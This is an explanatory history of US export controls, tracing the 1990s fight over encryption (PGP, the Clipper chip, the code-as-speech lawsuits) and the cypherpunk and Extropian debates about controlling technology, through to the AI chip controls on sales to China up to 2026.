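# From fighting encryption export controls to supporting AI chip controls, 1990s to 2026

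## Background: encryption, AI chips and how export controls work

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside guns and missiles, and required a government licence to export it. Since October 2022 it has also required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Programmers, academics and privacy activists fought the encryption controls for most of a decade. Some of them now support the chip controls, as do many people who work on the dangers of advanced AI, a field that grew partly out of mailing lists the encryption campaigners used. Critics of the chip controls often cite the encryption dispute as a precedent, because the government tried to stop encryption from spreading and failed.

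### Encryption and interception

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Traditionally, the sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to share it without anyone else seeing it. To avoid this problem, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford, proposed in 1976 that each person have two keys. Anyone can look up a person's public key in a directory and use it to lock a message, but only the matching private key, which its owner never shares, can unlock it.

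A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, the first practical system of this kind. In a small example, the receiver starts with two prime numbers, 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The receiver then picks two exponents, 3 and 7, whose product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. That is easy with a number this small, but nobody knows how to factor a 600-digit product of two primes in any useful time. The owner of a private key can also use it to transform a document into a digital signature, which anyone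 can check with the public key. Several proposals for tracking AI chips depend on digital signatures.

Ordinary one-key ciphers get their strength from the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. At 56 bits it needs a little over two years, and at 128 bits about 10²² years. In the early 1990s US officials readily approved mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, because keys that short could be found by trying them all.

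The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI taps telephones under court orders. Strong ciphers caused both agencies little trouble while few people outside armies and embassies had them, but personal computers made them available to many more people. The export rules did not forbid Americans to use strong encryption within the United States, but a software company that had to weaken its product for foreign buyers was often reluctant to maintain a second, stronger version for domestic ones.

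### How a US export control works

Two sets of US export rules apply to encryption and AI chips. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related know-how, which the State Department lists in the US Munitions List. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR using the Commerce Control List. An item on the Munitions List needs a licence for almost any destination. Under the EAR, whether an item needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the customer and the purpose. Most encryption software fell under ITAR until the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department. AI chips have always been under the EAR.

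AI chip controls still overlap with the older encryption controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, amends regulations that still cite Executive Order 13026 among their legal authorities. Clinton used that order to make the 1996 transfer. Some AI chips also fall under the encryption part of the control list because they have built-in encryption functions. The newest chip rule therefore lists those entries too, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

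An exporter applying the EAR first checks the control list, where each entry sets technical thresholds. For AI chips the main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. The exporter then checks the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules are strictest for that group and Macau.

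The customer or the intended use can be enough to trigger a licence requirement. End-user rules depend on who receives the goods. The best known is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for items others can buy freely. End-use rules apply when the exporter knows, or has good reason to know, that the goods are for a forbidden purpose.

If an export needs a licence, officials judge the application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, a "presumption of approval" means they should expect approval, and "case-by-case review" means neither outcome is presumed. So a government can loosen or tighten a control a great deal by changing the policy, without changing the list of controlled items.

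Export controls also cover more than shipments from the United States. They apply to reexports from one foreign country to another and, under the foreign direct product rule, to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that rule, the US government would have little control over chips from Taiwan. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague there, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a "deemed export". This was a practical problem in the 1990s for cryptography professors with foreign students.

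The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its current powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS notes in its 2026 rule that the act exempts export control rules from the usual requirement for advance notice and public comment. A chip rule can therefore bind companies on the day it is published, and several have.

### Why AI needs so many chips, and who makes them

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games, are much better at this than ordinary processors. Most of the AI chips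 at issue in the export rules are descended from GPUs.

Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and use "compute" loosely to mean the processing power that performs them. Several US rules have used a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to mark out the largest models. Nvidia's H200 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a developer might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of this size would take almost 8,000 years on one H200, or about a month on 100,000 of them joined by fast links so that they work as one machine. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

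Few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers buy, and its quarterly report lists $75.2 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to 26 April 2026. AMD is its main American rival, Google designs its own chips, and Huawei leads in China. Nvidia and AMD own no factories for advanced chips and rely chiefly on TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. A government therefore has only a few companies to put pressure on, though some of them are in other countries. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* stresses how much the controls depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and notes that 29 per cent of ASML's sales in 2023 went to customers in China.

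Encryption had no such supply chain. The program at the centre of the 1990s dispute fitted on a floppy disk, and anyone with a copy could make another for free.

### The two disputes in outline

That program was PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released for free in June 1991. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let the government recover users' keys, and programmers and academics began to challenge the export rules in court. Clinton issued the order moving control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996. On 14 January 2000, the department published a rule that let companies export retail encryption products with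 keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review.

The chip dispute starts on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that used nearly every tool described above (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The rule put advanced chips, and computers containing them, on the control list and created an end-use rule for Chinese supercomputers. It also extended US control over foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The equipment controls took effect that day and the chip controls on 21 October. Officials justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own citizens.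 They did not cite loss of control over an AI system, the danger that most concerns many AI safety researchers.

The 2022 thresholds counted both a chip's processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China versions with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dated 17 October 2023, closed that gap by dropping link speed as a criterion and adding "performance density", which relates processing power to chip size. The new rule took effect on 16 November 2023. It also required a licence for controlled chips sent anywhere in the world to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

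In its last days, the Biden administration issued a far broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing with national quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would count exports to each country against a limit on total processing performance, with separate arrangements for approved data-centre operators, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule also controlled the unreleased weights (the learned numbers) of certain advanced models. BIS issued it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and told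 enforcement staff to ignore it. The text nevertheless remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Policy on sales to China then centred on two Nvidia products. Nvidia had designed one of them, the H20, to stay under the 2023 limits. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that the chip would need a licence, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials began to review applications in late July. Some Chinese customers got licences, but Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August that it had shipped nothing under them. By then the government expected a 15 per cent share of H20 sales, though Fortune (2025) reported that no regulation set out this arrangement.

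The H200 is a much stronger chip. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could have it, a date that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) confirms, and the formal change came on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions are elaborate:

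- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples before export.
- The Chinese buyer has to check the identity of its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

Nvidia began receiving US licences to sell small quantities of chips to China in February 2026, but in its report for the quarter to April it recorded no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries did not come until August, under Chinese import licences. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the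 company had stopped shipping them, but she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Two days later a new rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies. And it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. (Readers who look it up will find "super intelligence" where earlier rules have "artificial intelligence"; a presidential order changed the official term.)

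In early December 2026, exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Applications for chips up to the level of the H200 can get individual review, while applications for more powerful chips face a presumption of denial.

### The people, and the question

The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who promoted strong encryption as a means to privacy and political change. Their movement formed around a mailing list that began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992, and the export rules were among its main targets.

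The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists. They wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, and they distrusted central control of any kind. They gathered around the Extropy Institute, which Max More co-founded, and its mailing list, where some cypherpunks also posted.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. Part of it grew out of the Extropian list and its offshoots, though many members joined later and by other routes. Its members do not all agree about export controls on AI chips.

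How far did people who opposed the encryption controls come to support the chip controls, and were their reasons consistent? The first question is a matter of record, but answering it requires naming individuals, because a community's position can change as new members join, even if nobody changes their mind. The second depends on why each person objected in the 1990s. Someone who fought the encryption rules because source code is a form of speech can consistently accept licensing for hardware, but someone who believed that no state should decide who may use powerful computers would find the two positions much harder to reconcile.

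## What cypherpunks and Extropians wrote in the 1990s

The cypherpunks never agreed on a programme, but they left two short manifestos, a book-length set of questions and answers by Timothy May, and the archive of their mailing list. The Extropians had an official statement of principles, which Max More revised several times, and an archive of their list also survives. In these texts, members of both groups explained why they objected to government control of technology.

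May, who had worked at Intel, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988 and gave out copies at a cryptography conference that year. He read it at the meeting that founded the cypherpunks in September 1992 and posted it to the list in November. He predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts over networks without ever learning each other's legal names, which would make it much harder for governments to tax, regulate business or keep secrets (May 1992). He compared the change to printing, which had weakened the medieval guilds.

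In *The Cyphernomicon*, a set of questions and answers, May (1994) told readers several times not to mistake his views for those of all cypherpunks. The cypherpunks mailing list had 500 to 700 subscribers and about 40 posts a day, so at least nine in ten subscribers wrote nothing on any given day. When May reported what "most" members believed, he meant the vocal majority. He thought most members leaned libertarian, but in the chapter *Goals and Ideology* he also mentioned Republicans and assorted leftists.

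Some members joined for practical reasons. *R.I.P. Cypherpunks* (Rodger, 2001), a history of the list for the news site SecurityFocus, describes Lance Cottrell, a graduate student who wanted to fight the Clipper chip, and Adam Shostack, who looked after computers at a Boston hospital and was interested in firewalls. The archives are good evidence of what a named person argued on a given day, but they cannot show what silent members believed. The Extropians archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people, but begins only in mid-1996, three years after the government announced Clipper.

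### The arguments against control

Hughes made the fullest case for privacy in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993. He defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals to the world. He argued that anyone who deals with you can remember it and tell others. A law could forbid them to talk, but Hughes thought free speech even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. The only protection left is to give other people as little as possible to talk about. A shop that takes cash for a magazine doesn't need to know the buyer's name, and an email provider doesn't need to know what its customers write. Hughes concluded that an open society needs encryption and anonymous ways to pay. His reasoning gives no grounds to object to licensing a piece of hardware as such, but it does if the seller has to find out who the customer is and what the customer does with the hardware.

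To argue that code is speech, Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said yes, under an exemption for material in the public domain, but would not approve a floppy disk with the same code. *WSJ editorial email or fax address?* (Karn, 1994), a post to the Cypherpunks list, contains his draft letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, in which he asked whether officials seriously believed that only Americans could type. *Electronic Speech* (Schneier, 1995) describes the department's eventual ruling as a restriction on a new form of speech.

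Karn thought the First Amendment protects a program printed on paper. If it does, the government has to explain why the same text loses that protection on a disk. The obvious explanation is that a computer can run the program from a disk at once, whereas someone has to type in the printed version first. With his joke, Karn was answering that typing is a trivial obstacle for a foreign government or company. Courts later had to decide how far the First Amendment argument protects software.

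Karn was also making the futility argument, the claim that a control will fail because the controlled thing will spread anyway. Hughes argued more broadly that cypherpunks would write privacy software and give it away worldwide, that nobody can destroy software once enough people have copies, and that a national law has no force beyond the border. May was slightly more careful and left open the possibility that a government could succeed. He wrote in *The Cyphernomicon* that governments could not stop most uses of cryptography without establishing a police state, and probably not even then.

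The manifestos contain little about the danger that deliberately weakened systems pose to ordinary users. Professional cryptographers pressed that argument harder. If the police can recover everyone's keys, a thief or foreign spy who breaks into the store of keys can too, and a mistake in the recovery system exposes everyone who depends on it. Rodger names Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who took part in the list, as an early critic of flaws in Clipper's security.

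May (1994) described a political version of this worry in *Crypto Anarchy*, a chapter of *The Cyphernomicon*. He asked readers to imagine a company that sells home cameras for parents to watch their children. The company then adds a link to a central office, which customers welcome because someone can watch the house while they are on holiday. A repressive government would then only have to make the link compulsory. May thought key escrow worked the same way, and he especially worried that operating system makers would build it in as an option. His example applies to hardware as well as software, since the danger comes from a feature that allows outside control, whatever its original purpose.

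According to Rodger, businesses complained that Clipper would undermine American products in a world market that did not require key escrow. A foreign bank had no reason to buy software that the US government could read if a rival in another country sold software that it could not. The strength of this argument depended on how well the foreign software could replace the American product. A company could make the argument without caring about liberty or privacy, and would lose interest once it could export freely.

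*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) gives a general reason to distrust officials who decide case by case. It draws on the economic idea of spontaneous order, in which many people acting on their own knowledge produce an arrangement that nobody designed. More wrote that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to control it. He also called coercion unacceptable, even for the good of the whole. The text does not mention encryption, but a licensing office that weighs each application on its merits is close to what More was attacking. Karn's experience illustrates the problem, because the same department gave him different answers about the same code.

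More (1998) softened the principles two years later in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, replacing "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". He now objected to "coercive central control" by experts, where the earlier version had objected to "central control" of any kind. He also wrote that Extropians were not attached to any particular laws or economic structures as ultimate ends, and that they favoured the rule of law over the arbitrary rule of authorities. Under the 1998 text, an Extropian could accept a clear rule that binds everyone equally, though probably not a system of secret or discretionary approvals. Both versions favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though More added that Extropians would not stifle progress.

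The most radical argument treats technology as a substitute for politics. Dai (1995) argued that there is little point in persuading the present government to hold back, because every government sooner or later tries to gain more control over its subjects. Dai thought it better to build technology that makes control impossible. May agreed, listing a preference for technological over legal solutions among the group's core values. He described crypto anarchy as a movement of individuals opting out, with no interest in winning elections.

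This differs from the futility argument, though the two are easy to confuse because both end in the failure of a control. Someone who opposes a control only because it is futile should drop the objection if the control turns out to work. But Dai and May would have had more reason to object to a control that worked, since they were trying to prevent that outcome.

### What May conceded about harm

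May wrote in his 1988 manifesto that many of the government's fears about strong encryption would prove valid. Criminals and foreign agents would use the new networks, people would trade national secrets and stolen goods, and there could even be markets for assassination and extortion. His longer 1994 list includes kidnapping, blackmail, bribery, tax evasion, the theft of company secrets and child abusers who encrypt their diaries. He admitted that some counter-intelligence work was useful and that encryption would make it harder, but he advised getting used to it.

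He gave several reasons for going ahead. He argued that closed doors also hide crimes, yet nobody bans doors. He did not consider developing an idea an act of aggression, so he denied any duty to show beforehand that the good effects would outweigh the bad. He also thought states were far more dangerous than private criminals, since by his count they had killed a hundred million people or more in the twentieth century. He acknowledged that nobody could know that crypto anarchy would not lead to barbarism or nuclear war.

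May did not regard all of these harms as bad. He wrote that assassination markets would have some good aspects and that certain politicians deserved to die. Few opponents of export controls would have agreed, and May said that several cypherpunks found his conclusions disturbing. He recalled that Eric Drexler, the engineer whose writing had made nanotechnology famous, was aghast when he heard about the assassination markets in 1988 and told him it was immoral even to keep working out the implications.

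Other members were more interested in how officials used such fears. *The Four Horsemen*, a 1995 Cypherpunks post by "aba", explained a standing joke on the list to a puzzled newcomer. The horsemen were drug dealers, money launderers, terrorists and paedophiles, whom officials reliably mentioned whenever they wanted to limit privacy. The joke fairly described a habit of politicians, but it did not address how much harm these criminals would do.

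May allowed that some technologies might be too dangerous to release. He wrote in 1994 that he used to be fairly clear that none were, with nuclear and biological weapons as the only clear exceptions. Key escrow made him reconsider, and he added surveillance systems to the list of things that somebody should perhaps stop. He did not mention AI.

### David Brin's case for transparency

The science-fiction writer David Brin shared the cypherpunks' fear of powerful institutions but thought encryption was the wrong defence. He made his case on the Extropians list in December 1996, while he was writing *The Transparent Society*. Brin (1996) wrote that the powerful had a window of opportunity to put up barriers that ordinary people could never match, however many copies of PGP they ran. Ordinary people would live in glass houses whether they liked it or not, he said, but they could still make sure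 that the powerful did too. He called such solutions mutual transparency and complained that he had never heard a cypherpunk admit they existed.

In another message, Brin said he refused to do without ordinary privacy, which he considered a product of freedom. He distinguished it from "Strong Privacy", which relies on encryption and secrecy to hide things that others might reasonably want to see. One reply, *brin on privacy*, agreed that there was a line between privacy and secrecy but said each individual should draw it, and asked whether Brin also opposed the secret ballot. Another member asked how Brin could realistically prevent anyone, especially the powerful, from keeping secrets. This is a serious difficulty, because a rule of openness that binds only the weak would amount to surveillance of them.

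The Extropians did not consistently support either side. Burkhead (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, dismissed encryption, comparing it to painting your windows black, but did not think Brin's transparent society made much sense either. Crocker (1997) admired the technology and welcomed electronic trade, but found the cypherpunks "a bit juvenile and paranoid". In 1998, McCluskey was willing to support Brin's efforts towards equality as long as the government did not enforce them, and thought Brin wavered on that point. He also quoted a passage from the finished book in which Brin called the cypherpunks some of the most brilliant "T-cells" society had produced.

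Brin's position allows for more regulation than Hughes's. Hughes would object to a rule requiring companies to disclose who uses their computers, no matter who enforced it. Brin would ask whether the public could watch the officials in turn.

### Nanotechnology and AI

People on both lists also discussed technologies that might kill everyone, and it was harder to argue against controlling these. Most of the discussion was about nanotechnology, by which they meant tiny machines, or "assemblers", that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. They used the name "grey goo" for a disaster in which such machines multiplied until they had consumed everything. In his book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler himself had argued for controlling the technology. In an undated essay, *They Haven't Got a Clue*, Henson called Drexler's case strong but had little hope that governments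 could control nanotechnology.

In September 1996 the novelist Damien Broderick proposed on the Extropians list that strong regulators license the users of dangerous machines and confine the work to sealed laboratories or factories. Clark (1996), in *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, replied with an almost pure form of the cypherpunk argument. Someone could smuggle out a device smaller than a grain of sand, or encrypt the design, hide it in a film and send it over the internet. Clark contrasted nuclear physics, which requires huge machines and factories that show up on satellite photographs, with nanotechnology, which people would be able to do in a kitchen.

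Clark's comparison implies that a technology is easier to control when it needs large, visible plants, and chip factories and the biggest AI data centres fit that description well. His second argument gives no such support for controls. He wrote that any government sooner or later falls into the hands of someone insane, and that a government that had managed to control nanotechnology would then be the greatest danger of all. If power is spread out, he argued, some people will survive even if most turn suicidal. He still granted that Broderick had identified a significant danger, and he answered "Damned if I know" to his own question about what would ensure a safe transition if governments could not.

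Two months later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, warned the list that careless talk could lead to a United Nations ban on nanotechnology and AI research. Yudkowsky (1996) thought a ban would push the work into secrecy and make grey goo or a dictatorship more likely. He also thought the delay would lead to more deaths, because about six thousand people died every hour and he expected the technology to prevent most deaths.

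The cypherpunks wrote less about the subject. In July 1997 May predicted that instructions for nanotechnology would join bomb-making recipes on the list of forbidden knowledge. Frissell (1997) pointed out that the authorities had not even managed to ban a book on building submachine guns at home. On the Extropians list in April 1999, a post called *Security and Bad Tech* applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if someone wrote an AI that could run on a home computer, its source code or something similar would soon turn up on a web page, however carefully its owners guarded it. Brown (1999) agreed that social control had never held back a new technology for long. Both pictured AI as a small program, much like PGP, which today's largest models are not.

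The sharpest exchange took place on 1 September 1999. Evans (1999) began it. He feared misuse by individuals more than misuse by governments, since some governments had been able to destroy the world for years and had not done it. He would not object if governments banned the development of assemblers, or even the sale of atomic force microscopes, which researchers would need. He thought a ban by a few countries could be quite effective because the work took a lot of money and organisation. He also thought regulation would only get harder with time. This argument is very close to the modern case for controlling chips and the machines that make them, but Evans wanted to slow nanotechnology so that people could turn to AI, which he considered safer.

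Yudkowsky (1999) replied within two hours in *Principle of Nonsuppression*. He argued that suppression would hand the technology to renegade states and criminals, and force AI projects into secrecy, where nobody could supervise them or correct their errors. He also thought that people who frightened politicians into banning nanotechnology would get a law against AI and genetic engineering as well. He was tempted to make opposition to suppression a principle of his movement, but said he was "still running the numbers".

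A member who called himself den Otter found this defeatist. Den Otter (1999) wanted someone to monitor AI research and curb it if needed, though not necessarily through a government ban. He thought that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons had probably saved everyone's lives. But he doubted that AI would be banned, because too much money was at stake. Yudkowsky retorted by asking whether he meant that AI was like strong encryption, apparently to remind him that money had not stopped the government from restricting encryption.

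But Yudkowsky gave way on nuclear weapons. He now said that trying to suppress the creation of a technology only did more damage, but that he was "fully in favor" of suppressing its proliferation. He added that if Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, succeeded first, it should conquer the world at once to keep everyone else from catching up. This was a quick reply in a mailing-list quarrel rather than a worked-out policy. Still, in the same message that compared AI bans to encryption controls, he defended keeping a dangerous technology out of other people's hands, which is also the usual purpose of an export control.

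In March 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* suggesting that humanity might have to give up some research in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology. *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (Trei, 2000) urged the cypherpunks to read it. Trei, who worked at RSA Security, said that Joy was no crank and that people should take the warning seriously. He also called the essay "manna from heaven" for anyone who wanted tighter central control, and expected them to cite it against privacy and anonymity.

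## What happened to the encryption controls

By the time Joy's essay appeared in March 2000, the US government had given up most of its controls on encryption exports. The controls had held back encryption in ordinary products for years before officials abandoned them, and the court behind the most famous ruling that code is speech withdrew that ruling within five months. These facts complicate popular accounts, which treat the end of the controls as a victory for the cypherpunks, won when the code got out and the courts declared it speech.

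### The munitions list and the 40-bit limit

The Munitions List covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality" (quoted by Judge Charles Richey in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). On its face, that included a spreadsheet with a password lock as well as an army's cipher machine. The breadth made some sense after the Second World War, when almost all buyers of cryptography were governments. But by the 1980s banks needed it too, and a cipher strong enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer could also protect a top-secret message. Whitfield Diffie, the co-inventor of public-key encryption, and the mathematician Susan Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that a munitions licence had to name the actual customer and could take months, while software companies sold through resellers and often had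 no idea who their customers were. The law also let officials block an export they thought unwise even when the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

The NSA first tried to control research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially told a professional society that a talk on public-key work by Hellman's group at Stanford might break export law. The university consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. Controlling products worked much better because American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. A separate, stronger version for the home market had to work with the export version, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

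In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit probably pleased neither side. Diffie and Landau estimated that an ordinary personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month, so the cipher was too weak to protect personnel records. But an interception system has to select messages within a fraction of a second, so the NSA would have had great trouble choosing what to record if even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption.

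### PGP on the internet and on paper

PGP exceeded the 40-bit limit. For each message, the program generates a fresh random key, encrypts the text with a fast one-key cipher, and then encrypts that short key with the recipient's public key. This gives the speed of an ordinary cipher without requiring people to share a key beforehand. Zimmermann was not known as a cryptographer before PGP. The one-key cipher he designed for the first version proved weak, and in 1992 he replaced it with a published one.

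Prosecutors took their investigation of PGP's export to a federal grand jury in San Jose and never explained why they dropped it. Diffie and Landau suspect the reason was a book MIT Press published in 1995, which printed PGP's entire source code in a typeface designed for scanners. The government did nothing about the book. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that Zimmermann had committed a crime by releasing a text that a university press was selling.

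PGP's own company also exported its code as a printed book in 1997. Gene Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls handing a box of the printed code to Lucky Green at a cypherpunks meeting. Green took it to FedEx, and the shipping slip soon appeared on a Swedish website. European volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Export officials at the Commerce Department called the company's lawyer in for questioning and told him two weeks later that selling a book was legal.

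Encryption moved from the Munitions List to Commerce's control at the end of 1996, before the episode, which is why Commerce officials were the ones asking questions. Hoffman therefore cannot be right that the episode got encryption off the list a few months afterwards. The book did show that treating paper and disk differently did little to stop people willing to spend time scanning, but it did not put strong encryption into the web browsers most people used.

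### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher. The government worried that criminals would buy it. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and officials persuaded AT&T to use it instead, partly by promising to buy a large number of the new devices at more than $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research laboratories, tells the story in his memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) and recalls that he and his colleagues learned of the scheme from the *New York Times* in April 1993.

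The Clipper chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. There are about 17 million times as many possible 80-bit keys as DES keys, so Clipper protected its users better against everyone except the government. The makers gave every chip a serial number and its own permanent "unit key". They split the unit key into two shares and gave each to a different escrow agency. Neither share alone revealed anything about the key.

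When a call began, the two devices agreed on a session key for that call. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, before the conversation. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted under the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole block under a "family key" shared by all such chips. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had accepted the field.

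Police with a wiretap order would record the field along with the call. They would decrypt the field with the family key, read the serial number and give it to the two escrow agencies with proof of their legal authority. The agencies would hand over their shares, which together formed the unit key. Police would use that key to decrypt the session key, and then use the session key to decrypt the call. The system did not depend on any weakness in Skipjack.

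Police access depended on the access field being genuine. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check the field only by its 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. In 1994, after the NSA lent him sample hardware, Blaze found that this was far too few to prevent forgery. Someone could build a device that exchanged Skipjack-encrypted messages with ordinary Clipper-type devices while sending a field that was useless to the police. The *New York Times* reported the finding on its front page.

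The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued Clipper as a federal standard, replied that the system had met its basic design objective of secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps, and stressed that its use was voluntary (NIST 1994). But the criminals the government wanted to listen to would have had an obvious reason to tamper with a chip, even if most buyers would not. Because Clipper was voluntary, they could also buy something else.

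Blaze himself doubts that a longer checksum would have saved the scheme. It would still have depended on a central store of keys, which critics had warned could be stolen, and on special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T ever produced a full product with the chip. Officials later renamed the idea "key recovery" and kept promoting it until the end of the decade, and NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) remained a federal standard until October 2015. Opponents of tracking features in AI chips now cite Clipper as a warning.

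### Three lawsuits over source code

Karn sued in September 1995, after the State Department twice rejected his appeals over the disk. Richey ruled against him six months later. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List. On free speech, he assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered source code. He then applied the Supreme Court's test for rules that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government may impose such a rule if it serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

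Karn answered that the control served no interest because the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this argument. He wrote that the President had to judge whether the spread of encryption harmed the country, and that a court could not second-guess this foreign policy judgement. He also noted Karn's concession that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk. Clinton's transfer order changed the rules while the appeal was pending, so in January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court. Its order, *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), was unpublished, and lawyers may not cite it as precedent.

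Daniel Bernstein had more success in California. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he noticed that the government controlled ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. To show that this made no sense, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turns a hash function into a cipher and takes up less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, an English description of it and even his academic paper, though it dropped that requirement for the paper after he sued.

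In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. When the Commerce Department took over licensing, she struck down its rules too. On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, two to one.

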